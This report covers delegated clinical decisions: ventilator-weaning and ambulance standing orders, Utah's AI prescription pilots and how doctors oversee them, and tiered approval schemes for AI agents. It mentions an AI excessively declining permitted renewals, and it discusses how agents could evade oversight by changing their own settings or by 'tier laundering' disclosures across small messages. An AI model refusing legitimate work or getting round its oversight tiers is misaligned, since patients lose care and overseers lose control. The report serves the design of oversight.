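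Krishnan, Moore and colleagues (2004), in *A Prospective, Controlled Trial of a Protocol-based Strategy to Discontinue Mechanical Ventilation*, published the full criteria that their intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins used. Nurses and respiratory therapists screened each patient once a day. If the patient passed, staff measured how fast and how shallowly they were breathing:

score = breaths per minute ÷ average litres per breath

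Staff did not need a doctor's order to test whether a patient could breathe with little or no help from the ventilator. They began a one-hour trial if the patient's score, which is breaths per minute divided by litres per breath, was 105 or less. A patient taking 30 breaths a minute of 0.4 litres each scores 75 and qualifies, but at 0.25 litres a breath the score rises to 120, which is too high. Staff told the doctors the result after the trial. A patient who struggled went back on full support until the next morning.

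| Criterion | Could a computer check it? |
|---|---|
| **Reasons not to start** | |
| Heart rate, blood oxygen or ventilator settings beyond set limits | Yes, from the monitors |
| The patient is on drugs that paralyse the muscles | Yes, if the drug record is up to date |
| A doctor has ruled out screening for this patient | Yes |
| Known or suspected raised pressure inside the skull | Only if someone has recorded it |
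| Unstable coronary artery disease | Partly, since "unstable" takes judgement |
| No cough or gag reflex, or no response to a painful stimulus | No, someone must examine the patient |
| **Reasons to stop** | |
| Heart rate rises by 20 beats a minute, or blood pressure or oxygen crosses a limit | Yes, from the monitors |
| Chest pain or changes in the heart tracing | The tracing, but not the pain |
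| Marked distress, breathlessness or agitation | No, someone must watch the patient |

A computer can apply most of the numerical limits more consistently than a tired nurse, although it may not detect that a sensor has slipped off a finger. Limits that depend on suspicion are harder to automate, because software can search the record for a diagnosis of raised pressure in the skull but cannot find a suspicion that no one has recorded.

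The veto lets a doctor withdraw a patient for reasons no one foresaw when writing the protocol. Doctors in the trial also took 10 of the 154 patients out of the protocol after it had started.

Some hospitals have already automated much of this work. Rose, Schultz and colleagues (2025), in *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation*, reviewed 62 randomised trials with 5,052 participants. The trials compared closed-loop systems, which adjusted the ventilator's support to the patient's needs, with ordinary care or a protocol that staff carried out. Automation shortened ventilation by 24% (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%) and reduced the need to put a breathing tube back in by about a quarter, with little or no difference in deaths. The reviewers rated the evidence for each finding as moderately certain. The effect on ventilation time varied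 widely between trials.

Weaning patients off a ventilator suits automation unusually well because the ventilator measures much of what the rules depend on and can restore support at once if it has withdrawn too much. Few other hospital decisions have both advantages.

### Controlled drugs in an ambulance

Paramedics often need to give opioids for severe pain or sedatives for a seizure, and no doctor is there to order them. The Emergency Nurses Association's *ENA Applauds the Signing of Legislation* (2017) describes how medical directors had long written standing orders for these drugs. But the Justice Department concluded that the practice needed a basis in legislation, according to *Please Support S. XX Protecting Patient Access to Emergency Medications Act* (2017), a briefing from NAEMT, an association of emergency medical technicians.

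The *Protecting Patient Access to Emergency Medications Act of 2017*, which the U.S. Congress passed in November 2017, lets crews give drugs in Schedules II to V without a doctor present if state law allows it and they have a standing or verbal order. A standing order is a written protocol in which a medical director sets the medical criteria in advance. A verbal order is given by radio or phone by a doctor or another authorised professional when a crew member asks about a specific patient. A paramedic whose patient does not meet the written criteria can therefore call for a decision instead of having to break the rules or do nothing.

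The Act makes the ambulance agency, under its medical director's supervision, responsible for ensuring that crews follow the law, that the drugs are secure and that records account for every dose the agency receives, gives or disposes of. The agency must also keep a record of its standing orders. Each crew member needs both a state licence or certificate and the medical director's approval.

The 2017 Act also changed the storage and record-keeping rules to suit ambulance work, according to the State of Maine's *Informational Bulletin RE Protecting Patient Access to Emergency Medications Act* (2026). The DEA's detailed regulations, *Registering Emergency Medical Services Agencies* (2026), followed more than eight years later, in February 2026, and took effect on 9 March. They let crews carry controlled drugs on their person or in a bag only while responding to an emergency. When crews stop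 for a meal and leave the ambulance unattended, they must return the drugs to a locked cabinet or safe and lock the vehicle. So the crew's ready access to the drugs ends with the emergency, even though the standing order stays in force.

### Do patients do better?

*Inpatient Computer-Based Standing Orders vs Physician Reminders to Increase Influenza and Pneumococcal Vaccination Rates* (Dexter et al., 2004) reports a randomised trial with 3,777 hospital patients. The hospital's computer identified eligible patients, then either sent the nurse a standing order at discharge or reminded the doctor to write an order. Among eligible patients, 42% got a flu vaccine under standing orders and 30% with reminders. For pneumococcal vaccine, the figures were 51% and 31%. The computer identified patients in both groups, so the gain came from removing the doctor's step. About half of the eligible patients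 under standing orders still did not get each vaccine.

*Effect on the duration of mechanical ventilation of identifying patients* (Ely and colleagues, 1996), the best-known trial of a ventilator-weaning protocol, randomly assigned 300 adults to a protocol group or a control group. Staff screened everyone each day, but only patients in the protocol group who passed went on to a two-hour breathing trial. Staff told the doctor when a patient succeeded. The median time on the ventilator was 4.5 days in the protocol group and 6 days in the control group. Complications, such as needing the breathing tube again, affected 20% of the protocol group and 41% of the control group. Time in hospital was about the same in both groups.

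Doctors in both groups still made the decision to stop ventilation, so the trial is evidence for delegating the search for patients who are ready, but it provides little evidence about delegating the decision itself. The median time between meeting the screening criteria and coming off the ventilator was one day in the protocol group, compared with three days in the control group.

Krishnan and colleagues used a similar protocol and found no significant benefit. Their 299 patients spent a median of 60 hours on the ventilator with the protocol and 68 hours without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 75% of patients in each group were successfully weaned. The trial had an 82% chance of detecting a difference of one day, so it could have missed a saving of a few hours. It also assigned patients by odd or even hospital number, which is weaker than true randomisation because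 staff can work out the group in advance.

The researchers think staffing explains the result. Their unit, at Johns Hopkins, had about 9.5 hours of doctors' time per bed per day, while Ely's had 3.5 and the units in two other successful trials had 4.0 and 4.7. The Johns Hopkins doctors also used a printed form on daily rounds that covered each organ system. They may already have been noticing patients who were ready to breathe alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because the four hospitals differed in many other ways, but it fits Ely's finding that much of the delay came after patients were ready.

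Cochrane's 2014 review *The usefulness of weaning protocols for reducing the time* pooled 17 trials with 2,434 patients and found that weaning protocols shortened ventilation by 26% on average (95% confidence interval 13% to 37%) with no additional harm. The size of the effect differed greatly between trials, and the reviewers could not explain the differences by type of unit or protocol. Another hospital therefore cannot count on getting the average benefit.

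Outpatient protocols give nurses more discretion over a longer period. *Effects of nurse-managed protocols in the outpatient management of adults* (Shaw, McDuffie and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 studies of diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. Sixteen were randomised trials, and the 18 studies included 23,004 patients, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Nurse Managed Protocols Improve Health Outcomes*. The Hospitalist reported that nurses adjusted doses in every study but could start new drugs in only 11.

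| Outcome | Average reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term blood sugar (HbA1c) | 0.4 percentage points | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) | 3.7 mm Hg | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Total cholesterol | 9.4 mg/dL | From a fall of 20.8 to a rise of 2.0 |

The improvements in blood sugar and blood pressure are modest, and the cholesterol result is compatible with no effect. The review had too little evidence on other outcomes to establish whether the protocols prevented heart attacks or caused more side effects. Many of the studies described their protocols only briefly, which makes it hard for a clinic to copy the ones that worked.

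### Patients the protocol does not fit

The Cochrane review found no benefit from weaning protocols in neurosurgical units. A likely reason is that the usual tests measure whether a patient can breathe. Someone with a brain injury may breathe well but be too drowsy to cough or keep their airway clear, so they could meet every numerical threshold in a protocol that works in a general unit. The Johns Hopkins criteria guard against this by requiring staff to check reflexes at the bedside.

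Staff also don't always apply a protocol to patients it does fit. In Krishnan and colleagues' trial at Johns Hopkins, staff screened patients on 86% of the days they should have, and gave a breathing trial on 88% of the days when a patient qualified for one. In earlier studies that the paper cites, the rate of breathing trials ranged from 10% to 81%, and one protocol that had succeeded in its original setting failed elsewhere. Some omissions are sensible, such as when a patient is about to have a procedure, but the Johns Hopkins records did not distinguish these from cases where staff forgot.

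The worst failures come when the main criterion is hard to judge. The Liverpool Care Pathway was a British protocol for people in their last days or hours, meant to bring hospice standards to ordinary wards. It guided staff on stopping unhelpful treatment, relieving pain and reviewing whether to continue fluids. The protocol depended on correctly recognising that the patient was dying.

Families complained that staff had put relatives on the pathway without telling the family, and had sedated patients or withheld drinks. An independent review led by Julia Neuberger, *More Care, Less Pathway* (2013), found that patients died peacefully where well-trained staff used the pathway properly, but that staff elsewhere had treated it as a list of boxes to tick. The review also stressed that doctors cannot tell precisely when someone has entered the last days of life. It recommended phasing out the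 pathway and giving each dying patient an individual care plan, with a named senior clinician responsible for it.

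## What limits apply where AI already prescribes?

Utah lets AI systems issue some prescriptions under written limits. Much like a standing order, these limits list the permitted drugs, set criteria for each patient and require difficult cases to be passed to a doctor. Private companies run the systems, and the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy supervises them. The office can waive particular state rules for one company at a time under an agreement that Utah calls regulatory mitigation. The agency that normally enforces those rules must also sign the agreement. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. An agreement lasts up to 12 months unless the office extends it, and the office can end it at any time.

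Among these pilots, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, while Nolla Health's decides whether a patient should start a new treatment.

### Doctronic's renewals

Doctronic, a New York start-up, signed its agreement in October 2025 and began renewing prescriptions in December. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite the word "draft", allows the AI to renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to start a drug or change a dose.

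A patient first proves their identity through an outside company and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks that the names match, then looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and it asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the AI sends it to the pharmacy, labeled as coming from an AI.

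The AI must pass a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, if the case is too complex, or if the patient's condition suggests a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The original list had 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) states that the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring and short courses of antibiotics. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) also reported that the list excludes painkillers, but it includes ibuprofen and naproxen, so the exclusion can only apply to stronger painkillers such as opioids.

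The laboratory exclusion still allows some drugs that call for testing. The same memorandum recommends that Doctronic have current test results on file before it renews apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners on its renewal list. The exclusion of controlled substances doesn't cover these drugs either, even though they are the kind of drug on the hospital high-alert list.

Doctors check the AI's work in three stages. Under the original agreement, they reviewed every decision for the first 250 patients before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every decision after it went to the pharmacy. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month.

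The office has since changed the first step so that each group of medicines advances separately, once doctors have reviewed 250 prescriptions in that group and the office agrees. This is an improvement, because the original rule would have produced an average of only 1.3 cases per drug if 250 patients had each renewed one drug. But groups can still be broad. The cardiovascular group includes both atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and furosemide, a diuretic that can upset the balance of salts in the blood. A good record built mostly on atorvastatin would be weak evidence about furosemide.

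### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health's pilot began on 5 October 2026. Its AI assesses a patient's acne and can prescribe only creams and gels from a short list that includes tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the AI cannot prescribe any oral acne drug, including isotretinoin (Accutane), which can cause severe birth defects.

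Fixed rules, which the office calls hard stops, block or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a medical reason not to use the drugs. Like the ventilator criteria, these rules depend on the information available to the software. A patient may not know she is pregnant. The AI also grades the acne, so if it mistakes a severe case for a mild one, the rule for severe cases may never apply.

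*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. In the office's own description, which is stricter in places, two doctors must approve each early prescription, and the AI can advance only after hundreds of cases with at least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops. The final check there is a monthly audit of at least 10% of cases. Both accounts move from approval beforehand to review afterwards and then to sampling.

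### Grading by drug and by track record

Both pilots grade the AI's authority in two ways.

| | By drug | By track record |
|---|---|---|
| What it determines | What the AI may ever prescribe | How closely doctors check its prescriptions |
| Doctronic | Renewals from a list of about 190 drugs | 250 prescriptions per group reviewed first, then lighter checks |
| Nolla Health | A few acne creams and gels | 100 patients approved first, review up to the 500th, then samples |
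| What can change it | A written amendment to the agreement | Enough cases and good enough results |

The office is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo. Within those limits, the AI's track record determines how much supervision it needs. Doctronic's AI does not gain permission to renew an opioid by renewing cholesterol drugs correctly, no matter how many it renews.

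The two gradings can still affect each other. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said the company hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. That would require a new decision from the office, which is sensible because success with tablets is not direct evidence about injections.

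An AI can also lose authority. In pilots like Nolla's, the company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours and stop the AI from prescribing alone, so doctors go back to reviewing every case.

In May 2026 the office proposed a middle level for riskier drugs on Doctronic's list. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the AI would ask about bleeding and send the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The first supply would last 30 days, the patient would see a doctor at about 90 days, and a doctor would then review the treatment twice a year. Patients taking the steroid prednisone long term would see a doctor at 60 days and then every three months. The office would not relax these requirements as the AI's record improved. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and has since removed it.

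### How much a clean record proves

A run of cases without an error doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true error rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound on the error rate, the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

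| Cases with no errors | Where the number comes from | Upper 95% bound | Errors per 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla's first stage | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | One group of Doctronic's drugs | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 | Nolla's first two stages | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,250 | Doctronic's original first two stages | 0.24% | 24 |

A perfect record over Nolla's first 100 patients would therefore be compatible with an error rate of almost one in 33. That rate may be tolerable for acne creams, since a mistake usually results in sore skin or a cream that does not work, and the patient can stop using it. It would be far too high for a blood thinner. Ruling out an error rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without an error.

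Even these bounds are optimistic, because they hold only if the reviewing doctors catch every error. If the doctors catch only half, 500 cases with no detected errors rule out an error rate above 1.2%, not 0.6%. The nurses in the double-checking simulation caught fewer than half of the wrong doses.

The number of relevant cases may also be much smaller than the total. Suppose 25 of Nolla's first 500 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all 25. The other 475 provide no evidence about whether it misses hard stops, and 25 successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%.

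A record is also good evidence only about the software version that produced it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. A more permissive version would decide some cases differently, so the earlier record would only partly apply to it.

Sampling has a different weakness, which is that a small weekly sample can miss rare faults for a long time, even though it detects common ones quickly. Suppose an AI issues 200 prescriptions a week, one of them dangerously wrong, and a doctor checks 20 at random. The doctor has a 10% chance of seeing the dangerous one in any given week and a 35% chance of seeing none in ten weeks, by which time ten patients have received a dangerous prescription. If a faulty update made one prescription in five wrong, the same sample would have about a 99% chance of including an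 error in the first week. Sampling an agent's logs has the same limitation.

Doctronic's agreement adds a quarterly analysis of the cases that the AI passed to doctors. The analysis could show whether the AI is too cautious, but the most dangerous errors are likely to be among the cases it approved without passing them on.

### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the rest, the doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

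The second figure is less reassuring than it looks, because asking for a second opinion only when the first doctor disagrees can only raise the agreement rate. If Doctronic had to meet the 95% threshold that the office describes for pilots like Nolla's, it would fail on the first doctor's answers but pass on the combined ones.

The AI did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases. Reviewers thought it was right in 69% of those and too cautious in 31%. Excess caution is the safer kind of error here, but it still takes up a patient's time and could leave them without medicine.

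The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has begun an independent review. The reviewers also judged the second-opinion cases using information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the AI did not find it, the AI and the doctor could agree on a wrong answer.

An earlier status update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. The company rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. Doctors were still approving every renewal then, so the safety record reflects the AI and the doctors together. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk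 to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

### What doctors object to

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also objected on medical grounds that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects and new interactions and decide whether the dose is still right. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

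The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This answers the call for an immediate suspension better than the objection to later stages, when some renewals will reach patients before any doctor sees them. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

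National groups raised similar concerns. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

The sharpest disagreement is about missing information. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not whether their kidney function has fallen or their blood pressure is now too low. In its May memorandum, the office concedes that this matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic treats, but replies that ordinary care often has the same gap. Busy clinics approve renewals with little review, telehealth doctors often lack earlier records, and Utah pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the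 quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission.

Comparing the AI to a pharmacist is only partly fair, because a pharmacist can see the patient and may know them. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a critic who notes that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril.

The office considered requiring access to a patient's full health record or a free telehealth appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic offer both and record why patients decline. A strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, who may have the most to gain. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no regular doctor.

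Supporters also argue that delay is dangerous. The memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking prescribed medicine. But patients stop taking medicine for many reasons, including cost and side effects, and faster renewal helps only some of these patients.

### Who answers for a mistake

Every prescription goes out under the name and licence of a human doctor. In Doctronic's agreement, however, the state promises not to discipline that doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the doctor does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. The doctor therefore accepts less responsibility than one who signs a Schedule II prescription, although patients can still sue.

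The office requires companies to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or to self-insure. Doctronic has a policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK. But the office found that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports a price of $4 per renewal, so the cap would have been $200 for almost every patient. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

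Nolla's contract included this protection from the start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids the company from using its terms to limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts had not settled how to divide the blame, mostly because no one had yet brought them the question.

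### Federal law and the FDA

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. This does not mean the FDA has found the system safe. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes the work of researchers who ask whether such a system should need FDA review as a medical device before it reaches patients.

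The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress from Representative David Schweikert, would let AI systems prescribe FDA-approved drugs within federal limits if state law also authorises the AI to prescribe them. A temporary waiver like Utah's might not count as that authorisation. The bill was still a proposal when the law firm Quarles described it in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, after Utah's first pilot had begun. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and a member will then have to reintroduce it.

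## How can an agent's actions be sorted by harm and reversibility?

Utah's pilots grade only prescriptions. An agent in a clinic's office might read a calendar, move an appointment, pay a supplier and email a test result, so it needs a scheme that covers very different actions. *Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes sorting every action into four tiers by its stakes and reversibility.

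### Act, notify, approve, forbid

| Tier | Which actions | What the agent may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Act | Low stakes and reversible | Go ahead, while software keeps a log | Look up an order, read an account balance |
| 2. Notify | Medium stakes | Go ahead, but tell the user at once and leave time to revoke | Schedule an appointment, pay a scheduled bill |
| 3. Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | Wait until a person approves | Adjust a medication record, issue a refund |
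| 4. Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Nothing, or act only if several people authorise it | Issue a clinical decision, sign a contract |

Bahidika lets each organisation decide how to measure stakes and reversibility. An organisation could judge stakes by the money at risk, the number of outsiders affected and the legal exposure. For reversibility, it could ask whether and for how long software can roll the action back, and whether outsiders can see the action. It has to write down the measures it chooses so that an auditor can check them.

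The examples are defaults that a clinic would have to adjust. For example, putting clinical decisions in tier 4 would forbid what both of Utah's systems already do. Renewing a cholesterol prescription and starting chemotherapy are both clinical decisions, so the category is too broad for a single tier.

The definitions also overlap. Tier 4 covers irreversible actions whatever their stakes, and Bahidika calls email intrinsically irreversible. Taken literally, the definitions would forbid every email, but the tier 2 examples include non-critical emails. The scheme makes sense only if irreversibility raises the tier of actions that could do real harm, but not of trivial ones.

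Tier 2 is supposed to give the user time to revoke an action, but emails normally go out immediately. The clinic's software would have to hold each message for perhaps ten minutes, or the notification would come too late for the user to stop the email.

Tier 4 combines an outright ban with a rule that several people must approve an action. Joint approval suits a very large bank transfer, because a business sometimes has to make one. A ban suits another of Bahidika's examples, changes to the agent's own oversight settings, because an agent that could change those could move any other action to a lower tier.

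### A pilot on 177 incidents

Bahidika piloted the tiers on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The April 2026 version held 1,449 incidents. Annotators from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, had agreed on classifications for 214 of them, and 177 of those classifications recorded both the level of harm and how autonomously the system was operating. The table shows how Bahidika used these two facts to assign a tier.

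| Harm level in the database | Pilot's name for it | Tier if autonomy is low | Tier if autonomy is medium or high | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Negligible | 1 | 1 | 119 |
| Harm could plausibly happen | Minor | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Near miss | Moderate | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Harm happened | Severe | 4 | 4 | 41 |

Tier 1 contained 121 incidents (68%), tier 2 had 9 (5%), tier 3 had 6 (3%) and tier 4 had 41 (23%). Three annotators had also classified some incidents separately, and Bahidika compared the tiers their answers produced. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from κ = 0.58 to κ = 0.77.

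Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by luck)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If both annotators assigned the four tiers in the pilot's overall proportions, they would agree on about 52% of incidents by chance. A κ of 0.58 would then mean that they agreed on about 80% of incidents, and 0.77 would mean about 89%.

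That agreement is respectable, but the annotators recorded harm and autonomy, and the pilot then used its table to turn those into tiers. The κ values therefore show that CSET's annotators read the same reports in similar ways, but they are not evidence that two people would put the same tool call in the same tier.

The pilot also leaves out reversibility, which is half of the scheme. It uses autonomy instead, but how independently a system acts has no bearing on whether anyone can undo the result. Autonomy also has little effect on the tiers, because medium and high autonomy lead to identical tiers and low autonomy changes the tier of only five of the 177 incidents. The tiers therefore nearly duplicate the harm levels, and the 23% of incidents in tier 4 are those in which the annotators recorded that tangible harm had happened.

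CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* explains that the harm levels separate harm that happened from harm that nearly happened or could happen, and that any injury counts, even scraped skin. The levels do not measure severity either, so a scrape is "severe" in the pilot and lands in tier 4. Discrimination that causes no injury, damage or financial loss is "negligible" because the database records it in a different field. CSET left a measure of severity for future work.

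This cannot work for setting tiers, because a tier has to be set before the agent acts, when nobody knows the outcome. In one of CSET's own examples, a self-driving car fails to see a red light and drives through it. If it hits a pedestrian, harm happened. If the pedestrian jumps clear, it was a near miss. If the junction is empty, harm could plausibly happen in future. At medium or high autonomy, the same mistake would be in tier 4, tier 3 or tier 2 under the pilot, depending on which of these happened.

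The pilot appears to reverse the autonomy scale. Bahidika describes level 1 as low autonomy and level 3 as high, but according to AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, level 1 is a fully autonomous system and level 3 is one that makes suggestions for a person to accept. The field definitions in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* match the charts. By coincidence, correcting the scale would barely change the totals, adding one incident to tier 1 and taking one from tier 2.

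It matters more for the pilot's other main result, an analysis of whether the tiers would have prevented the 41 incidents in which harm happened. Bahidika concludes that the scheme would have forbidden the actions in the 26 incidents (63%) with medium or high autonomy, and would have required only a tier 2 notification for the 15 with low autonomy. This contradicts the pilot's table, which puts all 41 in tier 4. If notification is right for those 15, tier 4 shrinks from 23% of incidents to 15%. If the autonomy scale is reversed, the scheme would give the weakest oversight to the 15 incidents in which no human was overseeing the system.

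Bahidika also applied the tiers to 72 incidents with an older classification that did rate severity, and only 7% fell in tier 4. Bahidika attributes the gap partly to the other sample being newer and broader, but that sample's lack of a severity scale is at least as plausible an explanation.

Bahidika calls the pilot exploratory and acknowledges that it assumes perfect enforcement and does not address false positives. An incident database cannot provide a false-positive rate because it leaves out the actions that went well. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* offers a better measure of harm, using a language model to rate incidents from the same database on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. But those ratings are also made after the outcome is known. A fairer test would be to give several people a list of ordinary and dangerous tool calls without the outcomes and check whether they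 choose the same tiers.

### How Microsoft, Amazon and others draw the lines

The four tiers have close relatives in working software. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research prototype whose agents browse the web, run code and handle files. Its developers give each type of action one of three labels:

- Always irreversible, such as uploading a file. The user must approve it.
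- Never irreversible, such as scrolling a page. The agent goes ahead.
- Maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button. A language model judges whether the user must approve it.

The middle label exists because the same action can have very different effects: a click can open a menu or buy a car. The judging model receives the proposed action and the task history. It is instructed to require approval when unsure, or if the action could affect someone's safety, harm privacy or data, affect other people, or take complicated steps to undo. The labels therefore concern only reversibility, and only the judge assesses the stakes. As a result, a harmless upload always interrupts the user, and an action that a developer wrongly labels "never" does not reach the judge.

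Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system. Four supported requiring approval for payments. Six thought it was unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, since that carried little risk. Two others liked having more approvals than necessary. People who use the same agent for the same job can evidently want different approval thresholds.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives its customers similar advice in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which has tiers for acting, notifying and approving but none for forbidding. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that checks a list of banned actions first, then a list of permitted ones, and sends anything on neither list to a person.

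| | Agent acts alone | Agent acts and notifies | Agent waits for approval | Agent may not act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahidika | Low stakes, reversible | Medium stakes | High stakes or hard to reverse | Catastrophic or irreversible |
| AWS | Low risk, reversible | Medium risk | High risk or irreversible | No tier, but a filter stops policy violations |
| Mozannar and colleagues | "Never", or "maybe" if the judge allows it | No such tier | "Always", or "maybe" if the judge asks | No such tier |
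| Huang and Zhou | On the permitted list | No such tier | On neither list | On the banned list |

The gate that Huang and Zhou describe refers any unanticipated action to a person. A scheme that sorts only the actions its designers listed needs a similar rule, since agents often get new tools.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the reviewer does not answer. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system uses a safe default. Waiting is the safe default for a payment, but it could be the most dangerous choice for a message from a patient with chest pain, so the clinic has to set the default separately for each kind of action.

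### What makes an action reversible?

"Reversible" covers several facts that can come apart. Suppose the clinic's agent cancels all of tomorrow's appointments by mistake at four in the afternoon. Four questions decide how reversible that is:

- Does an undo exist? The calendar keeps earlier versions, so staff can restore the bookings.
- How long does it stay open? It lasts until other patients book the empty slots.
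- What does it cost? A receptionist may spend two hours phoning people.
- Have outsiders already seen the result or acted on it? Patients who received a cancellation text may have gone back to work or made other plans.

Undoing an action can also take more work than it is worth. If the undo would take a specialist three days, living with the mistake may be better.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two researchers in the US Federal Reserve System, put the chance of noticing a mistake in time into a formula. They borrow it from banking, where the loss on a bad loan depends on how much of it the bank can recover:

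severity = size of the harm × (1 − recoverability)

recoverability = chance that someone notices in time × chance that they can then fix it

Suppose permanently losing a deleted record would cost the clinic £20,000, and restoring it from backup works nine times in ten. If staff use the record daily, they might have a 95% chance of noticing the deletion before the backup expires. Recoverability is then about 86%, and the severity is £2,900. With the same backup, if the record belongs to a patient who comes once a year, the chance of noticing in time might be 5%, and the severity is £19,100.

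The clinic can therefore lower an action's tier without improving the agent. It can move deleted records to a holding folder for 90 days, delay outgoing emails, or have the agent prepare changes that take effect overnight. Bahidika recommends such designs and notes that they allow lighter oversight. But a clinic that must erase someone's data permanently cannot keep a copy indefinitely.

### Why reading can be irreversible

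Reading a file doesn't change it, so Bahidika almost always puts reads in tier 1. But a read can also disclose information. Nobody new learns anything if the clinic's agent reads tomorrow's appointments to a receptionist, but if it reads them to a caller who claims to be a patient's husband, he learns that the patient is attending the clinic, and that disclosure can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee put leaked data in the same class as destroyed systems and irreversible payments.

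A read can also make a later disclosure possible. Once an agent has read a diagnosis, it can put that diagnosis in an email, and several small messages can together leak what no single one would, which is an example of tier laundering. The clinic could reasonably let its agent read clinical notes without approval when the task gives it no way to send anything out, and require approval when the task involves outside email. In safety tests, Mozannar and colleagues told their agent to read a private key, a file that works like a password, and the agent asked for permission first.

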